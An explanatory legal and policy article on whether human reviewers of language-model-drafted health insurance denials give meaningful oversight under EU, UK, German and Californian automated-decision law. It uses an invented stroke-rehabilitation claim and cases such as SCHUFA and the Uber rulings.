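# Whether human review of automated decisions is meaningful when reviewers see model drafts

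## What does a person do when reviewing a decision a model has drafted?

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided, or proposes to decide, about someone. Health insurers and public bodies increasingly use language models, AI systems that read and write text, in this process. The model reads a case file and drafts a decision, usually with a summary of the file and written reasons. Before the decision goes out, a reviewer must approve the draft, change it or reject it. The word "reviewer" also covers someone who re-examines a decision after a complaint. The reviewer's role matters legally because data protection law's special rules on automated decisions do not apply when human involvement is meaningful.

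Much of this happens within utilisation review, an insurer's assessment of whether care is medically necessary and covered, before, during or after treatment. Its best-known form is prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. A check on continuing treatment is called concurrent review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from a US health policy research organisation, separates prior authorisation from claims review, in which an insurer usually decides after the care whether to pay for it and how much. The terms are easily confused because a "claim" can come before or after the service under the US federal rule for employer health plans, as the Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs* explain. The timing matters more to the patient than the label, because a wrong refusal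 before or during care can stop the care, while one afterwards leaves someone with a bill.

AI is already common in this work. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. In it, 37% reported using AI for prior authorisation, 44% for claims and 56% for utilisation management broadly. Those figures are two years old and count any use of AI, so they do not show how often a person receives a finished draft. Newer projects go further. The insurer Humana and the Louisiana hospital system Ochsner are piloting AI that largely automates the request process (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*). In 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people,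 began a trial called WISeR that combines machine learning with human clinical review in six states, according to the magazine Undark (2026). *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that insurers' denial rates for prior authorisation ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025.

### A claim for more days of rehabilitation

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is in an inpatient rehabilitation hospital after a stroke. On day 13, the hospital asks her insurer to pay for seven more days. The insurer's criteria allow further days only while a patient cannot safely continue therapy at home or in a less intensive setting. A model summarises the file, applies the criteria and drafts a denial of payment from day 14. Its summary covers her therapy scores and her steady progress with a walking frame, but omits a nurse's note that she fell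 on day 12 while getting out of bed at night. A clinician who read the whole file would have granted the days, so the draft is wrong. The reviewer who receives it has forty such cases in an eight-hour shift, or twelve minutes for each.

Real disputes look much like this. Ziegler (2026) opens a law review article with the case of Carol Clemens, who entered a skilled nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse and learned ten days later that her insurer was refusing to pay any more.

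Insurers have no direct access to medical records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff at hospitals and doctors' offices often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Those staff may now use a model too. DIHI's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations* describes a tool at Duke in which a language model checks a patient's chart against the criteria for a drug, gives staff a checklist for selecting records and drafts the cover letter. At intake, the insurer's reviewer can therefore see what the hospital sent, but not what it held back or never wrote down. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools for judging when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about support at home. In the invented claim, the hospital sends 140 pages with the nurse's note on page 96, and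 if it had left that page out, even the most careful reviewer at the insurer could not have found the note.

Software can also help at intake by flagging missing information. In the Medical Economics interview *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), Brian Covino, chief medical officer of the prior authorisation company Cohere Health, described a system that immediately alerts the submitter if, for example, an MRI is missing. He also said that often 85% to 90% of cases are complete and appropriate, and that doctors can get approval for those within about a minute. Covino has a commercial interest in the product, but if his figure is roughly right, it changes the reviewer's job. The easy approvals never reach a person, so reviewers see only the remaining cases.

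Next, the system looks up the rules and pulls the relevant facts. Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, publishes a sample template for this work, the *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, though it doesn't show what any insurer actually runs. Under the template, the model verifies the doctor's registration and the diagnosis and procedure codes, searches for the coverage policy, extracts clinical data from the documents and maps them to the policy's criteria, in that order. The reviewer sees the policy and passages that the model found, but won't see a policy the search missed or pages the model took nothing from unless he opens the file himself.

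The summary omits the fall. An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement, which he can check against the page it came from. Anthropic's template has the model warn the user when its confidence in the extracted data drops below 60%, but that may not help here, since a summary of the therapy notes can be accurate in every line and still omit the fall. Some doctors already suspect that insurers' models make such omissions. ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* describes a doctor whose well-documented request for adenoid surgery was denied. The doctor believed that the insurer's language model had processed only part of the note, though the denial may have had another cause.

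Reviewers were given faulty files before language models existed. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a doctor at the insurer Cigna who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. In one file, the nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn was the one who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day noticed and corrected the mistake, which averted an almost certain denial. An attentive reader could notice that mistake because it was on the page, whereas the missing fall is not.

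Then the model makes its recommendation. Anthropic's template allows three: approve, deny, or "pend", which means holding the case and asking for more documents. By default, an unmet criterion leads to a denial and insufficient evidence leads to a pend. The model has plenty of evidence about the stroke patient's walking, all of it favourable, so it treats the criterion as unmet and recommends denial instead of requesting more documents. The reviewer sees "deny" next to a policy paragraph and some supporting therapy notes. He cannot see how close the decision was, or that one more fact would have reversed it.

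The drafted letter puts this into prose, giving specific reasons, policy references and a notice of appeal rights. In the invented claim, the reviewer receives the letter with the recommendation. In Anthropic's template, the user confirms or overrides the recommendation before the model writes the letter. Either way, the reviewer can quickly check the wording and citations, but he can tell whether the reasons are complete only by reading the file.

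The reviewer can change everything at sign-off. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes the model's initial checks as ones "to be verified by a human reviewer". But the template's stated aim is to cut a review from 30–60 minutes to under five, and it allows one to two minutes for the stage that includes confirming or overriding the recommendation, writing the letter and recording an audit trail. Nobody can read 140 pages in that time, and the reviewer's twelve minutes are not much better. He can approve the draft with a click, but to find the fall he has to go through nursing notes that the draft gives him no reason to open.

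### After the letter goes out

The reviews described so far happen before a decision takes effect. When review comes afterward, payment has already stopped and the patient has to act. She knows that she fell but not that the summary omitted it, because the letter gives the grounds for the denial and cannot list what the model left out. If she complains that the insurer ignored her fall, she gives the next reviewer the fact that the first one lacked. If she complains only that she still feels unsteady, the next reviewer may go back to the same summary.

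People with private health coverage in the United States can appeal within their plan and can also seek an independent external review, as KFF explains. An appeal reviewer can see the original file, the denial and whatever the patient or her doctor adds, but not how the first reviewer reached the decision, unless someone recorded it. The entry may look the same whether the first reviewer spent ten minutes in the nursing notes or only ten seconds before approving the draft. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits, in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded at least in part. This figure is a poor guide to how many denials are wrong, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to. It does show that appeals often change the decision. For the stroke patient, an appeal may come too late if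 she has already gone home because she could not pay for the extra days.

### Scores, recommendations and full drafts

Officials and clinicians worked with machine output long before language models, but usually with less of it. KFF notes that decision trees, which are fixed sequences of rules, have generated treatment approvals for some time. Other tools produce a score. In 2017 police in Durham, England, adopted one that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high and left officers to decide between custody and rehabilitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Officers frequently followed the rating, so even a category alone can influence a decision.

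For the stroke patient, a score might be a predicted discharge on day 14. The reviewer would still have to read the file, apply the criteria and write the reasons, and he might come across page 96 while doing so. With a recommendation ("deny from day 14"), he no longer has to apply the criteria, but he still has to find the grounds. A full draft also includes the grounds, already written as a letter.

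The language model makes that last step possible because it can read free text, such as nursing notes, and write an argument from it. When Anthropic announced its healthcare tools, it said that Claude can check clinical criteria against patient records and "propose a determination with supporting materials for the payer's review". A draft with page references lets the reviewer confirm a statement in seconds, and a model can process 140 pages that a tired person would skim. But the draft also takes over the tasks in which reviewers used to examine the evidence themselves. Mello and colleagues are concerned that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, they may give medical reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer. They say that evidence on how well the tools work in insurance is scarce, although experiments in medicine have found that wrong suggestions lower clinicians'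 accuracy.

### When a signature is not a check

Automation bias and anchoring can each lead a reviewer to fail the stroke patient. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. The reviewer shows it if he leaves the nursing notes unopened because the summary looks thorough, or if he reads about the fall but decides that the system must have accounted for it. Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a later judgement, even when the person tries to judge independently. An anchored reviewer reads the note and takes it seriously, but because he started from day 14, he grants two extra days where a reviewer with no draft would have granted all seven.

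A rubber stamp is an approval given without an assessment that could have changed the outcome. It need not involve bias, since a reviewer who distrusts the model but has forty cases to clear may still approve them without such an assessment. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes human oversight as active involvement, in which people assess a system's outputs and override or disregard them where necessary. A person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it does neither, and the EDPS's 2025 report treats the resulting process as equivalent to an automated one.

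Any review should be judged by whether the outcome would have differed if the draft had been wrong. In one version of the case, the patient has not fallen, stopping payment on day 14 is correct, and the reviewer approves the draft after two minutes. In a second version, the patient has fallen and the nurse's note is in the file, but the draft is the same. If the reviewer would again approve it after two minutes, his review protected nobody in either version, even though the first decision was right.

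Whether a review is meaningful can depend on the type of error. A reviewer who always compares the letter with the policy but never opens the notes would catch a draft that applied the wrong criterion and miss every fall the draft left out. A reviewer who reads the nursing notes at the end of a shift and overlooks one line has made a real assessment and got it wrong. The patient still receives the same letter as if the reviewer had approved the draft without checking it, and the insurer's file may show the same approval.

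## When does human involvement take a decision out of the automated-decision rules?

European data protection law treats a real assessment by a human reviewer differently from a rubber stamp, even when an insurer's file records both the same way. Its rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The United Kingdom now has a rewritten version of that article.

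Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, in which software uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health or reliability. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) drew three conditions from Article 22(1) in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) In Case C‑634/21* (2023), generally known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has one of those effects on the person.

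A refusal to pay for a week in hospital is a decision, and there is little doubt that it significantly affects the patient. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists denial of insurance and access to medical treatment among the things to consider when judging significance. When a model drafts the denial, the argument is therefore mostly about whether the decision was "solely" automated.

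The CJEU read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle on solely automated decisions, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A health insurer that uses health data also needs either explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. It must tell customers that it takes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic. If a reviewer's involvement is real, none of these special requirements apply, and the insurer has to follow only the GDPR's ordinary rules.

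### Involvement that changes nothing

The GDPR does not say how much a person has to do to take a decision out of Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions. The EU's data protection authorities partly answered this in 2018, in guidelines known as WP251. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes the main passage. (Its title uses "intervention" for a person's part before the decision takes effect, which this account calls involvement.) Under WP251, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

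WP251 also describes a decision that is not solely automated, and the example looks much like a drafted denial. An automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and "takes account of other factors" in making the final decision. So an insurer can give its reviewers drafts without falling under Article 22. The example gives less guidance on a reviewer who considers no other factors because the draft appears to contain everything he needs.

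The AEPD breaks the general standard into conditions that an organisation can check. The person must have the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer who has to enforce a judge's parole decision cannot change that decision or the risk score behind it. The person also needs enough training to dispute the output, which for an automated diagnosis means being a health professional in the relevant specialty. Finally, the person must be independent. An employer can undermine that independence by limiting how many outputs staff may dispute, or by making a dispute burdensome for whoever raises it. The AEPD adds that heavy investment in a system can discourage people from questioning it.

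A model's draft causes the most trouble under the AEPD's last heading, "means". The reviewer should be able to see the data behind the output and contextual data not used in the automated decision, and needs enough time for each decision. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which works out at 21 pages a minute. It says this would not generally be feasible, but it gives no figure for a feasible pace.

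### Uber's risk team

WP251 is guidance and does not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal used the same idea to decide a case. On 4 April 2023 it gave three rulings in disputes between London drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols told them to examine facts beyond the software's information before confirming fraud. As described, this process is close to WP251's example of a recommendation that a person properly reviews. But the court held that three of the four closures were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions,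 and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

WageIndicator's summary, *April 2023*, gives more of the court's reasoning. Uber claimed that risk staff in Kraków investigated each case manually after a fraud signal. The court found that Uber had not shown this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". It also noted that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the court as rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

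The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had held a personal interview with the driver before closing the account, and BDK Advokati report that this made actual human involvement plausible enough for the court.

These findings concern proof as much as conduct. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków staff read their cases rather than just clicking through them, and that a written protocol was not enough to show it. It did not establish that the staff had skipped the reading. An insurer with an excellent review manual but no record of what its reviewers did could end up in the same position.

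The importance given to the interview is harder to apply to insurance. It may have counted for so much partly because an interview is easy to prove. But an interview does not guarantee a real assessment, since a manager can listen politely to a driver and then do what the software recommended. Nor is one necessary, since a claims reviewer may read every page without speaking to anyone. For the stroke patient, the nearest equivalent would be a call to the rehabilitation hospital to ask whether anything had happened since the last therapy note, which could well have revealed the fall.

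The Amsterdam rulings also made it more important whether a decision is solely automated. The Dutch legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš examines all three rulings in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023). The drivers wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests but limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. On the Amsterdam reading, an insurer with a genuine reviewer does not have to explain to the patient under this provision how the model arrived at the draft, even if the draft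 persuaded the reviewer.

### When a score is already the decision

In SCHUFA, by contrast, the court asked whether the decision had already been made before the last person in the chain acted. It hardly considered what that person did.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, an agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

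The CJEU rejected that division of labour. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so that the term can include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the process was automated, since software had produced the score. On the effect on the person, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

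The court also saw a risk of circumventing Article 22, and a gap in legal protection, if the score were treated as mere preparation for the bank's decision. The agency would then fall outside Article 22 and would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because it generally did not know how the score was calculated.

As a result, an output's legal status can depend on how it is used. Genicot points out that a score may be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not when another bank weighs it among other factors. The agency producing the score has to know which rules apply before it processes the data, though it may not know how its customers will use the score. Insurers that use one drafting model across several review teams could face a similar problem if one team works through the files and another approves every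 draft it receives.

### Does the reasoning reach a drafted denial?

A draft is in some respects a stronger candidate than a credit score for counting as an automated decision. With a score of 85.96%, someone still has to set the threshold, but a draft that reads "Deny payment from day 14" already contains the outcome, and the accompanying letter contains the reasons. If reviewers issue nearly every such letter unchanged, the effect on patients is similar to the effect on borrowers whose bank turned them down because their score was too low.

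However, the facts of SCHUFA differ in two important ways. First, the case involved three parties, and the CJEU tied its argument about circumvention to that arrangement. There is no comparable gap when an insurer runs its own drafting model, or has a supplier run it on the insurer's instructions, because the same company produces the draft and issues the decision. The patient knows whom to ask, and the company can find out how its own system works. Second, the court had no review by bank staff to assess. The referring court's question assumed that the score was automated, so the judgment sets no test for how much work a bank employee would have had to do to make the decision the bank's own.

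The ruling fits better where an insurer buys a prediction from a separate company. Suppose that company decides for itself how to use patients' data and forecasts that the stroke patient will be ready to leave on day 14. If the insurer stops payment on the forecast date in almost all cases, the situation again involves three parties and an outcome that follows an automated output. A court could treat the forecast as the decision even if a clinician at the insurer signed the letter.

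Extending SCHUFA to drafts written in-house creates a problem if "draws strongly" refers to agreement alone. Reviewers can agree with a model often because they copy it, or because it is usually right and they have checked carefully. Under an agreement test, a team that read every page could still be issuing solely automated decisions because its drafts were good. WP251 avoids this by asking about the person's actual influence. It is probably more sensible to reconcile the two by reading "draws strongly" as dependence, meaning that the outcome would have followed the draft whatever else the file contained. No ruling discussed here settles that, and an insurer would be unwise to treat the absence of a third party as a complete defence.

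### The UK's statutory test

UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition is in Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases qualify.

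The UK used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. It now generally allows them with safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to contest it, and a right to have a person review it afterwards. Health insurers gain less from this change than most businesses because Article 22B still forbids significant, solely automated decisions based even partly on health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the insurer can show both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

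The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 says what a person should do for the involvement to count:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and the factors behind the decision.

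The ICO does not regard these criteria as exhaustive, but the person should meet them for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no meaningful human involvement. An insurer that carefully examined one draft in twenty would learn something about its model, but the other nineteen decisions would still count as solely automated.

The human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Designing the system or merely entering data for it to process happens too early to count. The ICO wants a record of how the reviewer took part. If the Amsterdam court had had such a record for each driver, it could have checked Uber's account against it. These requirements come from a consultation draft, so the final wording may differ.

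The last criterion on the list is ambiguous when the model has written the summary. The ICO's phrase, "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based", could mean the patient's whole file or only the material the model used. A reviewer who checks each therapy score cited in the draft has arguably considered the data on which the draft was based, even without reading the nurse's note about the fall. WP251's wording is "all the relevant data", and the AEPD expressly includes what the automated decision left out. Both cover omissions better, and the UK's final guidance could easily adopt one of them.

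### The "red" candidates

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, describes employers that used software to score job applicants. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded from the evidence that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

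In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's red, amber or green rating alongside the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice prioritises the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though the manager was free to read the answers and clicked the button.

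It contrasts this with meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, including the candidates' responses, and can also consult other material such as CVs before deciding on each person. The software can be the same in both examples because the distinction depends on the work people do on each case. One recruitment round can therefore contain both kinds of decision.

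This is the closest official example to a drafted denial. The word "deny" can signal to a busy reviewer that the case needs little attention, as "red" did to the hiring manager, and in both settings the full material is one click away. But the hiring manager was choosing among many people and could ignore the bottom of the list, whereas an insurer's reviewer has to decide every claim. These are also a regulator's findings from its work with employers, and no court has tested them. Still, they rule out the easiest defence of a cursory review, that the reviewer could have looked further if he had wanted to.

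The recruitment findings also cast doubt on official estimates of how common automated decisions are. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The assessment notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that true prevalence is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But those findings show employers applying that label to decisions the ICO considers solely automated, so the survey figures are probably too low, although nobody can say by how much. In separate government research that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these figures also rely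 on how organisations describe their own practices.

### The 825 million euro fine

Uber also received the largest penalty in this area. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about profiling. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed.

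CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. On that finding, the authority had no reviewer's work to judge, so the large fine does not show how it would treat a weak review process.

Uber disputes part of the decision. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's policies include human reviews. Uber maintained that it had never automated permanent deactivations and did not permanently close accounts for suspected fraud without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If the appeal depends on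 whether people took part in the permanent deactivations, the court may have to decide what that involvement had to include. The decision as it stands does not settle whether it is enough for a reviewer to see a draft and approve it. The 2023 Amsterdam ruling, which involved a risk team and missing evidence, is the more useful precedent for insurers, despite the smaller sums.

### California, and a proposed change in the EU

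California's regulations under its consumer privacy law take a similar approach. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. This addresses the omitted fall more directly than the UK draft does, because the reviewer must consider more than the output.

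The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and give businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. It is doubtful whether they cover health insurance. An earlier draft listed insurance among the significant decisions, but the final list omits it. The list does include the provision or denial of healthcare services, and a patient could argue that refusing to pay for a hospital stay amounts to denying care. An insurer would answer that it refused payment, not treatment. It could add that California's privacy law exempts much medical information that other health privacy laws protect.

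In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision, which would make it easier for many companies to do without a reviewer. It would not specify what a reviewer has to do, because the rule would still depend on the word "solely". The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

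### The rehabilitation claim under these tests

Suppose the stroke patient's claim arises in a European country, with the same file and draft. The reviewer is a qualified clinician with full authority to grant the seven days, so he meets the tests of authority and training before he begins the review.

If he approves the denial after two minutes with the letter, the decision is solely automated under WP251 and under the ICO's draft criteria. His authority does not change this, because he made no assessment that could have affected the outcome. The insurer then needs one of the narrow grounds for automated decisions with health data. It may well have none if it assumed that his signature was enough to avoid the automated-decision rules.

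A reviewer who spends his twelve minutes comparing the letter with the policy and checking each cited therapy note is harder to classify. He had some real influence because he could have corrected some kinds of error, but he never considered the nursing notes. His review looks insufficient under WP251's "all the relevant data" standard but might pass under a narrow reading of the ICO's fifth criterion, so the insurer and the patient would both have a respectable argument.

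The insurer's own timetable would be evidence against it. To read forty 140-page files in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer would have to read between 11 and 12 pages a minute. That is a little over half the rate in the AEPD's example of an unworkable load, and still far faster than anyone can read clinical notes. Not every file will be that long, and a good reviewer knows which pages to open first. But an insurer that claims its reviewers consider all the relevant data in every case would have to explain how they do so.

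If the reviewer opens the nursing notes but overlooks the fall, his involvement is still real, so Article 22 does not apply. Other rules, including insurance law and, for some insurance systems, the EU AI Act, govern the quality of the decision. In this narrow respect, the patient has more rights if the reviewer approves the decision without really considering it than if he makes an honest mistake, because a solely automated decision would entitle her to information about the logic and, in most cases, to a new review by a person.

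She will struggle to find out which of these reviews she had. If she asks whether the decision was automated, an insurer that believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will say no, probably in good faith, as most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment work would have. Her best chance of showing otherwise is a record, if the insurer kept one, of which pages the reviewer opened, how long he spent on them, and what he concluded from them.

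## What must a right to human review after the decision provide?

Suppose the stroke patient's insurer concedes that nobody really assessed her claim before the denial went out. The decision was therefore solely automated, and the insurer has to show that the law allowed it to decide this way. It usually also has to offer her human intervention, meaning that a person reviews the decision if she asks.

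Offering a review afterwards does not make an unlawful decision lawful. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions to deactivate drivers "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, distinguish decisions that need a person in the loop from those where a person steps in only on request.

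### When an insurer may leave a denial to software

An insurer can rely on contract, which seems the most natural of the three grounds in Article 22(2) of the GDPR (contract, law and explicit consent), only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Paying claims is the purpose of the policy, but automating the decision may not be necessary for that, since insurers assessed claims with people long before they had software to do it.

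The European Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22 would greatly weaken that objection, but the change may not survive. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

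Almost everything in a rehabilitation claim is health data, so the insurer also has to satisfy the stricter rule in Article 22(4), which a contract alone does not satisfy. Unless a law allows this use of the data for a substantial public interest, the insurer needs the patient's explicit consent. The patient must be free to refuse consent and can withdraw it later, so the insurer still needs people who can decide claims without the software.

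The UK's wider permission helps insurers mainly with claims that involve no sensitive data. An insurer could now let software refuse a claim for a delayed suitcase without showing that automation was necessary for the contract. For health data, both conditions in Article 22B are stricter than they first appear.

Under the first condition, the decision must be based "entirely" on processing to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, this requirement covers all the personal data behind the decision, not only the health data. If the insurer has consent to use the hospital file but adds information about the patient's living arrangements from another source without consent, the decision does not meet the condition.

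The alternative is a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. UK data protection law recognises that insurance purposes, including handling claims, can meet the public interest requirement. But the insurer must still show that its use of the data is necessary for that interest, and saving a clinician's time on each file seems unlikely to meet that test.

### Germany's rule for insurance claims

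Germany has used the legal-authorisation ground to make a rule for insurers, Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which covers decisions about benefits under an insurance contract. *Automated individual decision-making including profiling*, an English translation from the German data protection firm DATUREX, gives the text as of May 2024 and notes that the amendment in force since January 2025 changed other sections.

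The section permits a solely automated decision when the insurer grants the person's request or applies binding remuneration rules for medical treatment. If the insurer refuses any part of the request under those rules, it must offer human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. It must tell the person about these rights by the time it notifies them of the refusal. Insurers may use health data in both situations, with specific safeguards.

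Section 37 allows software to approve all seven of the stroke patient's extra days. If a doctor bills her €90 for a consultation and the binding fee schedule allows €60, software may also pay the €60 and refuse the other €30, as long as the insurer offers her the safeguards.

The drafted denial from day 14 fits neither situation. The insurer has not granted the request, and paying for three of the seven days would not have counted as granting it. It is not applying a fee schedule either, because the dispute is over whether she can safely continue therapy at home. An insurer might argue that its coverage criteria are also binding rules, but "remuneration" suggests rules about the price of treatment, not the need for it. DSGVO-Portal's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, a separate translation, uses the same word. A German insurer would therefore need her explicit consent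 or a real assessment by a person before issuing this denial. Section 37 does not cover Germany's statutory health insurance, which insures most of the population under social law instead of a private contract.

This division is sensible because a wrong clinical refusal can leave a patient without care, while a wrongly granted claim costs the insurer money, and applying a fee schedule takes fairly little judgment. In its comments on an earlier reform draft, GDV, the German insurers' trade association, asked lawmakers to allow fully automated decisions on claims generally, so that insurers could serve customers and injured people quickly in high-volume business. That argument is reasonable for a broken windscreen, where a fast refusal and a later review may suit everyone, but it is much weaker for a hospital patient who cannot pay for her stay while she waits for the review.

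### The safeguards after an automated denial

When an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", which Lazcoz and de Hert call vague. Regulators enforce the three rights. Lazcoz and de Hert report that in 2021 the Italian authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations, including failing to provide these safeguards for automated decisions based on contractual necessity.

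Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision, whatever its legal basis. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. The UK regulator expects people to use several of these rights at once, so a single letter from the patient could invoke all of them.

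Most of the detail comes from ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft repeats what the regulator asks of human involvement, including that the reviewer has suitable training and authority to change the decision, and that the review is recorded. The reviewer also needs access to all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and must consider any new information or evidence from the person affected. Random spot checks do not satisfy the right to review, because it belongs to the individual who asks for one.

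The duty to consider new evidence makes review after the decision stronger, in one respect, than a check before the denial. Once the patient writes that she fell on the night of day 12, the second reviewer has to consider the fall, even if the model's summary left it out. He could find the nurse's note on page 96 within minutes because he would know what to look for.

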